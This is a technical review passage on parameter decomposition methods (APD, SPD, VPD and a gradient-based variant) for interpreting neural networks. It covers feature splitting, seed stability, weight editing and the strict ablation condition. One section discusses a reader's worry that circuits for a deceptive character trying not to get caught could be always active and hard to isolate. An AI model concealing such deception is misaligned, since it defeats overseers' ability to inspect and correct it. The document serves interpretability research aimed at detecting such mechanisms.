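VPD also passed a direct test for feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (use is measured differently here than above). For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate what a layer does to its input. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

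VPD needed fewer active pieces than transcoders to reach the same accuracy when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as they had trained VPD. VPD's extra loss was still steadier, staying between about 0.3 and 0.4 whether they replaced layers singly or together. The transcoders' extra loss rose by a factor of 3 to 20 when the test differed from their training.

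Different random seeds still gave noticeably different decompositions. The researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run and found an average cosine similarity of 0.28. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs had something in common. But VPD's input and output directions, compared separately, scored only about 0.5, against 0.81 for the latents of single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

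To test practical use, the researchers rewrote one subcomponent's output direction to make the model finish emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples changed the model's other predictions less. The researchers had also picked a task that seemed to have its own subcomponents, so the experiment shows only that such edits are possible.

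### Can it separate mechanisms that are always active?

When the researchers announced VPD, one reader asked whether it relied too heavily on each mechanism being active on only a few words. The reader worried that the most important circuits, such as those for goal-directed reasoning or for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, might be active much of the time. Later training could make such circuits more active than they were on the original text data.

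One of the researchers replied that VPD can find subcomponents that are important on nearly every word. In the second attention layer, it had found one that was important on 96.7% of words and another on 99.8%. Together they directed attention to the preceding words, across several attention heads (the parallel units that make up the layer). The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle if many circuits in one layer were active on every word. In theory, it should separate two circuits that are active on much of the data, unless they are always active together, but it was unclear whether it could do so in practice.

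The reply answers only part of the objection, because finding one mechanism that is always active is easier than telling two of them apart. In the hidden-identity network, SPD found two pieces for the identity matrix, but many other pairs would have worked equally well. If two real mechanisms shared a matrix and both were active on every input, minimality would not determine how to separate them.

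### A branch that kept gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey took a different route in April 2025, between the APD and SPD papers. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition, also looks for low-rank directions in parameter space, but it decomposes gradients instead of testing ablations. For each input, it measures the difference between the network's output and a baseline output, and takes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for a shared set of directions $v_c$ that can rebuild every such gradient from a few terms:

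$$\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x|\theta),\,y_{\text{base}}\big)\approx\sum_c a_c(x)\,v_c$$

Most of the coefficients $a_c(x)$ are zero on any one input. This method treats gradients as data and learns the directions from them, whereas APD used gradients to rank components it was already training.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* contrasts gradient-based methods with its own approach, which measures the effects of ablations directly instead of using local approximations. A gradient describes small changes to the weights, so gradient-based methods should share APD's difficulty with saturation. That matters less to a researcher who wants to know which small weight changes would alter the model's behaviour on certain inputs.

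### What survives of APD

The successors kept APD's goals while changing how they pursue them:

| Requirement | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces sum to the weights | Squared-error loss | Squared-error loss | Exact, with remainders |
| Few pieces matter per input | Fixed $k$ | Importance penalty | Importance penalty |
| Each piece is simple | Penalty on singular values | Rank one, in one matrix | Rank one, in one matrix, with a frequency penalty |
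| Unneeded pieces are removable in any combination | Partly tested after training | Random masks | Random and adversarial masks |

Bushnaq and colleagues also reused APD's description-length objective to group subcomponents after training. They start with every subcomponent in its own group and merge groups to reduce a similar description length, calculated with the number of groups in place of the number of components. The procedure compares importances only at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act on different words, as the two sides of an attention computation often do.

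The strict ablation condition gained the most importance. In APD it was an assumption, partially checked at the end, but Bushnaq and colleagues make it a fourth requirement alongside the original three. They argue for it with the example of a decomposition that has a separate component for every training input, which amounts to a lookup table and closely resembles APD's specialist networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues also want unneeded pieces to be harmless in any combination so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose one input needs pieces A and B, and another needs B and C. If the condition holds, A, B and C together should give the right output on both inputs, and a researcher can extend the explanation one input at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much adversarial robustness this requires, or whether their language model decomposition has enough.
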